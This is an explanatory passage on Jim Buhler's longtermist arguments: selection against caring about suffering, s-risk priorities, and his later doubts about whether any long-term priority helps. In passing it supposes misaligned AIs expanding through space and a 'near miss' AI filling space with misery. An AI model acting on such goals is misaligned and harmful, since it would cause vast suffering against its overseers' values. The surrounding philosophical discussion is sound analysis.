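This is also why alignment keeps its value in the model. If humanity's civilisation is going to claim a region anyway, aliens cannot make up for what it does badly there. Riché compares the marginal value of several kinds of work, assuming that an aligned future is worth 1 and the odds of alignment are even. Allowing for aliens reduces the value of work against nuclear and biological extinction from 0.12 to 0.03. The value of work that makes alignment more likely, given that humanity expands, stays at 0.22. The value of work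 to stop a misaligned AI from expanding rises from 0 to 0.12. Such work could include giving early AI systems an active preference against colonising space, which people could remove later if the systems turned out to be correctable. AI safety work that mainly keeps humanity in existence would become less important.

### What successors would neglect

The curse gives Buhler a more direct reason to prioritise s-risks. Upside-focused successors would create good things without encouragement from us, but we could not count on them to prevent suffering. Few people work on s-risks now, and he expects the neglect to grow. Longtermists today would therefore have a comparative advantage in reducing these risks.

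In the closing post of the sequence, Buhler wrote that the stronger the curse, the more we might want to prioritize lasting reductions in s-risks over other long-term work. He left open how to measure the curse and how likely early lock-in is. In a later comment, he described selection against caring about suffering as one of possibly many considerations, some of which he might never become aware of.

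Riché commented in 2023 that if fewer powerful agents care about suffering, conflicts between them may cause less of it, presumably because threats to create suffering work only on agents who care about it. Buhler agreed that this was relevant and distinguished three strengths of the curse. If it is weak, our successors still care about suffering but less than we do, and he did not know how that would change conflicts. If it is strong, they are roughly indifferent, so suffering from conflict becomes less likely, but suffering from accidents and side effects does not. If it is extreme, they value suffering, perhaps as something that makes joy feel real, and every kind of s-risk becomes more likely. This reasoning applies only to s-risks far enough in the future for selection to have had time to change values.

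If competition wears away concern for suffering, it should also wear away any safeguard that slows expansion, which makes it hard to reduce such distant risks now. A safeguard would have to last a very long time and put its users at almost no disadvantage.

Buhler's one concrete proposal for AI might meet the second requirement. He suggests developing effective safeguards against near misses, so that upside-focused AIs do not have to give up much of what they value to prevent suffering themselves. A near miss is an AI whose goals are close to human values but differ in a way that produces great suffering. For example, an AI whose goal is to create vast numbers of happy minds, but which misjudges which experiences are pleasant, could fill space with misery. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have less reason to create such minds. Brian Tomasik, whose work on near misses Buhler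 cites, warns that in some such cases, promoting your values more effectively makes the future worse by those values.

Buhler does not say what the safeguards would consist of. If they were instructions that later AIs could inherit, Shulman's reasoning about probes suggests that carrying them would hardly slow those AIs down. But someone would have to find instructions that work and get them into the AIs before the race began. If the instructions failed, an upside-focused AI would have little reason of its own to repair them.

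## 2025 and 2026: doubt about whether any long-term priority helps

In 2023 Buhler asked what the selection against concern for suffering implied, all else equal. Other considerations also matter, and he has since come to doubt that anyone can weigh them well enough to say whether a long-term priority does more good than harm. His sequence *On Cluelessness* collects the argument, which he began in a short post in November 2024 and developed over the following year.

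### Two kinds of cluelessness

The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished simple from complex cluelessness in 2016. Moving your hand to the left might disturb the air in a way that eventually causes a hurricane in Bangladesh, but so might keeping it still. This is simple cluelessness, because nothing favours either possibility and you can treat them as equally likely and ignore them. You face complex cluelessness when you have strong reasons both for and against thinking an act does good overall, and no principled way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of arguments that the world is overpopulated and arguments that it is underpopulated. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving each side exactly 50%.

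Buhler (2025), in *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, treats the question of who would replace humanity as a case of complex cluelessness. An alien civilisation that took over our part of space would be more advanced than ours and in many ways wiser, which is a reason to expect it to do better. It would probably also hold values suited to expansion and care little about suffering, which is a reason to expect it to do worse. For this second reason he cites his own posts from 2023. (In those posts he expected the same selection to act on humans who expanded far enough, so it counts against aliens only in comparison with humans who have not been through it.)

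Someone in this position might hold an imprecise credence, a degree of belief given by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. The earlier formula for the value of preventing extinction, *H* − *pA*, shows how this affects a decision. In an example with invented figures, the value of human colonisation, *H*, is 10 and the chance that others would replace us, *p*, is 60%. If the evidence about aliens allows any expected value *A* from 5 to 25, the value of preventing extinction ranges from 7 to −5. On the standard rule for imprecise credences, one option beats another only if it does better across the whole range, so neither preventing extinction nor not preventing it beats the other.

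This differs from thinking that the good and bad effects exactly balance. If they did, a small extra benefit of 1 would settle the matter. With the range, it only moves the limits to 8 and −4, so the total could still be good or bad. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield calls this "insensitivity to mild sweetening".

### Dog vs Cat

In *The ‘Dog vs Cat’ cluelessness dilemma (and whether it makes sense)*, Buhler (2024) imagines a billionaire who wants to give almost all his wealth to either dog shelters or cat shelters. He asks an adviser known for unusually good forecasts which would be better, counting every effect on everyone until the end of time. A donation that large would change people's attitudes to animals, what they buy, how the economy grows, and perhaps who fights in a third world war. The adviser has no idea which choice is better, or whether either is better than giving nothing.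 Buhler likes this example because few readers start out feeling that one option is obviously right, though they might when comparing a malaria charity with one that grants wishes to sick children.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the question is simply very hard. He thought that good thinkers who spent months on it would come to prefer one option. He guessed that switching to the better kind of shelter would be worth more than a cent but less than $100, so the analysis would not pay for itself. He agreed with Buhler that we can't assume the unknown effects cancel out, but he expected them to favor the same option as the known ones. He reasoned that the considerations we know of are something like a sample of all of them. The sample is surely biased in places, but he saw no reason to expect it to mislead us on average.

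Buhler answered with an example from his earlier subject, value selection. He supposed that he was clueless about whether a civilisation that replaced ours would be better or worse. The selection against caring about suffering is only one of possibly many considerations, and he may never become aware of some of the others. He wrote that his credence is so imprecise that "I can't compute the expected value of reducing X-risks", unless he stops trying to count all the consequences impartially.

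Cotton-Barratt thought that imprecision usually means only that we have not finished thinking. He imagined a bet that pays $2 if the 20th digit of pi is even and costs $1 if it is odd. Before doing any calculation he could not rule out any probability from 0 to 1, yet he would happily take the bet. Anthony DiGiovanni, whose work on unknown outcomes Buhler draws on heavily, replied that 50-50 odds are plausible here because nothing we know about pi favours odd or even digits. The bet is worth 50 cents on average at those odds. The example shows that we should not refuse a good bet just because we have not finished thinking, but it does not help us choose odds when there is evidence on both sides.

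### Where optimism might come from

Many longtermists reach a verdict on X-risks, and in March 2025 Buhler asked how they do it. He listed fifteen factors that could matter, including whether digital minds can be sentient, whether humans will spread wild animals to other planets, how many actors will share control of advanced AI, and what to make of factors nobody has thought of. He argued that nobody can weigh all these without "judgment calls", meaning intuitions that the evidence neither clearly supports nor clearly undermines. Two experts who know the same arguments could disagree only because their intuitions differ.

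His post of 3 March argues that evolution never favoured people who made these judgments correctly. Our ancestors could die from failing at basic logic, but not from being wrong about the far future. A reader pointed out that forecasting an election also takes intuition. Buhler agreed, but replied that some election forecasters have shown that their intuition beats chance, while nobody has shown this for judgments about how an act affects everything until the end of time.

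Three weeks later, in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, Buhler (2025) suggested that evolution may have biased optimistic longtermists, who believe that we can and should help humanity survive and reach a bigger future. Evolution may have favoured people who found survival and large populations appealing, whether or not these make the far future better. Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument, because it questions a belief by questioning where it came from. Buhler said that the argument was valid but not necessarily strong. He also noted that it doesn't support pessimists who think humanity's survival would be bad, since undermining the grounds for a belief does not establish the opposite, so agnosticism might be the right response.

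Cody Fenwick objected that Buhler had no evidence that evolution selected for such optimism. It is easy to invent a story in which almost any belief helped our ancestors reproduce, so Fenwick wanted findings from evolutionary psychology, including some reason to think the trait is heritable. He also noted that many people feel neutral about creating new happy lives, which is hard to reconcile with strong selection for the opposite intuition.

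Buhler answered that people who were optimistic about humanity's future had more children, all else equal, so the existence of the effect "seems trivially true" and only its strength is in doubt. He considered people who don't care about the far future irrelevant, because his question was why those who do care mostly favour survival. He had better grounds for calling his 2023 thesis trivially true, because expansion gains territory by definition. Nobody has shown that views about the distant future affect how many children people have, or that children inherit those views, so Fenwick seems right that the specific bias is speculative. This objection applies less to the post of 3 March, whose argument requires only that nothing made our judgment calls accurate.

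The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, who wrote *It's Not Wise to be Clueless*, objected more broadly that if a justified belief can't depend on judgment calls, we can't even be justified in believing that the external world exists. He argued that we have to make judgment calls and try to make them well. Buhler replied that he had not ruled out judgment calls and was asking only whether these particular ones are reliable.

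Chappell did not think that a belief's origin could settle this. He argued that evolution also disposes us to think that pain is bad, and pain *is* bad. Buhler gave the example of Alice, who favours having more people entirely because that belief helped her ancestors reproduce, and suggested that learning this would discredit her belief. Chappell answered that every philosophical belief has some cause unrelated to its truth, so we should examine the belief itself and keep it if it still seems right. He accepted that who starts from the right place is then partly a matter of luck.

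Chappell's reply works better for beliefs about what is good than for forecasts. Our belief that pain is bad may rest on nothing deeper than intuition. But whether our descendants will fill space with happy or miserable minds is partly a factual question, and there is good reason to trust someone's answer less if it comes from a disposition they would have whatever the facts were.

### Outcomes nobody has thought of

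Buhler states his doubts most fully in *Discussions of Longtermism should focus on the problem of Unawareness*, which he posted on 20 October 2025 for an EA Forum competition on the academic collection *Essays on Longtermism*. In it, a longtermist named Lola wonders whether to support a campaign for large-scale solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. She cares less about the effects she can list, such as those on temperatures and ecosystems, than about how the project would change the chances of various catastrophes over the very long run. She has never thought of many of the ways it could change those chances. Buhler calls her situation determinative unawareness, meaning that outcomes she has not thought of determine whether the act is good or bad overall.

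Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism in the same collection, propose adding a "catch-all" to the calculation to cover every possibility we have missed. If the catch-all has probability *q* and average value *U*, and the known possibilities have average value *K*, the act is worth (1 − *q*)*K* + *qU*. Buhler objects that nobody knows how to choose *U*. As an invented example, suppose *K* is 5 and *q* is 20%. If *U* could be anything from −50 to 50, the total could be anything from −6 to 14, however sure we are about *K*.

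Buhler doubts that we can learn much about *U* from how similar decisions turned out in the past, because the cases are too few and too different. The researcher Brian Tomasik imagined an altruist in 1800 who could not have foreseen today's world but might have guessed correctly that peace, wisdom and good institutions would be valuable. Even if promoting those things has done good so far, we do not know whether it will still have done good once we count digital minds, aliens and whatever else the far future contains.

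Buhler says he would change his mind if he learned that civilisations which would do more harm than good tended to die out before industrialising. Humanity's survival past that point would then be strong evidence that its future is worth protecting, even if we knew little about the details. He knows of no such pattern, but the hypothetical example shows that he still thinks a strong enough selection argument could guide action.

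Others are still trying to resolve this doubt. In *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) offered $7,000 in prizes for responses to DiGiovanni's sequence on unawareness, and up to $50,000 more for an exceptional response, such as an original solution.

### How the doubt spreads

Some longtermists try to avoid these problems by preserving option value, which means keeping humanity alive and free to choose so that wiser descendants can decide what to do. Buhler applies a distinction from DiGiovanni, who built on unpublished work by Anni Leskelä. A goal is outcome-robust if achieving it makes the future better once we count the effects we can't foresee. A project is implementation-robust if it advances the goal, again counting unforeseen effects. A project could fail either test. A campaign against a dangerous technology might fail the second, for example,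 by driving development into secrecy and so raising the risk it was meant to lower.

For option value to pass the first test, our descendants must come to know better than we do whether humanity's survival is good, and they must be right. Keeping humanity alive must also do more good if survival is good than harm if it is bad. That harm depends partly on whether our descendants could and would undo our mistake. Buhler thinks nobody can support these assumptions without making at least a few judgment calls.

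A longtermist who gives up on reducing X-risks could instead try to prevent a bad value lock-in that leaves humanity alive, such as a permanent dictatorship. Buhler replies that any such project will also substantially change the risk of extinction. If we don't know whether changing that risk is good, we don't know whether the project is good. Helping our descendants with research or money has a similar problem, because someone who can't tell whether it is good that they exist has little reason to think it good to make them more powerful.

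How widely the doubt applies depends on the size of these side effects, which Buhler asserts rather than estimates. Suppose preventing a bad lock-in is worth 5, and preventing an otherwise certain extinction could be worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000. If the project changes the risk of extinction by one percentage point, its total value lies between −5 and 15, and we can't tell whether it helps. If it changes the risk by a tenth of a point, the total lies between 4 and 6. His argument therefore works only if the side effects are large compared with the intended benefit. They may well be, given what is at stake in extinction, but some narrow projects could have side effects too small for the argument to apply.

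The argument also applies to s-risk work, since several of the lock-in strategies Buhler has in mind come from writers on s-risks. He does not revisit his 2023 proposal for safeguards against near misses, but the same doubt seems to apply to it, because safeguards that let upside-focused AIs expand with less suffering might also speed up their expansion or change which of them win.

Buhler raises the possibility that preventing an AI takeover would lose us a much better future. His premises also cast doubt on work to give AI good values, though this is an inference. An AI that cares about suffering would try to prevent it, but it might lose territory to AIs that don't care, and rivals could coerce it by threatening to create suffering. Buhler and his readers had already found these complications by 2023, and there may be others. None of this makes such work bad, and abandoning it would also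 have unknown effects.

### Buhler's position in 2026

In January 2026, a reader told Buhler that preserving option value was a principled way to act when we can't tell which acts are best overall, because extinction removes every chance to correct our mistakes. Buhler answered that this still assumes future people will use their options to make things better overall. He tentatively preferred bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding based on the rest. He had no idea whether relieving the agony of animals we can help soon is good once we count all its long-term effects, but he found doing so "far more justifiable" than reducing existential risks and leaving the decision to future people.

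Buhler is not sure that bracketing works, though. In one of his examples, a sniper can fire a shot that might kill a terrorist or a child, and we are clueless about which. The shot would also hurt her shoulder. If we bracket out the terrorist and the child, only her shoulder counts, so she should not shoot. Buhler came to find ignoring both people as arbitrary as ignoring only one of them.

One way to make the choice less arbitrary is bracketing, which means considering each place and time separately and setting aside those where we can't tell whether the act makes things better or worse. Buhler replied with a thought experiment in which a crystal ball happens to show a prison cell in Argentina. The cell will be empty if Emily shoots and full of starving people if she doesn't. Bracketing would then favour shooting only because the ball showed that cell, although the shot would affect countless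 other places it doesn't show.

In another of Buhler's 2026 examples, a friend offers you a choice between two deals. The first is $20 plus a share of her business's results this month, which could be anything from a $1,000 loss to a $1,000 gain, and you have no idea what to expect. The second is just $1. Bracketing would favour the first deal, but Buhler felt conflicted because the second is certain to leave you better off. The same conflict may arise in charity, where the benefit of helping animals now may resemble the $20 and the long-term effects the unknown share.

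He faces a practical version of the problem at Rethink Priorities, where he is tentatively in charge of working out how the Cross-Cause Fund could model "off-target" effects, such as a farming reform's effects on tiny animals in the soil. The work is a low priority. He expects the fund to count an effect as zero when its plausible values run from negative to positive and any precise number would be arbitrary. He describes this as an approximation to bracketing, so the zero does not mean he thinks the good and bad effects cancel out. He tentatively accepted that the best objection comes from donors who care specifically about not causing harm, since an effect that could be good or bad may matter a great deal to them.

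Buhler has not rejected all long-term work. In another 2026 comment he said there were plausible arguments both for and against the view that we can predictably help beings in the far future, and he mentioned his own work on preventing bad futures for animals in space. He was also "initially skeptical" that pausing AI development would lower X-risk from AI overall, though he had not yet examined the arguments in detail. This doubt is about implementation, since a pause might fail to reduce the risk even if reducing it would be good. He thinks people who work on long-term risks underrate the possibility that preventing small harms leads to bigger ones. Some researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk called this the "Smokey Bear effect", after the mascot of American campaigns against wildfires. Those campaigns stopped harmless fires and so made later ones worse.
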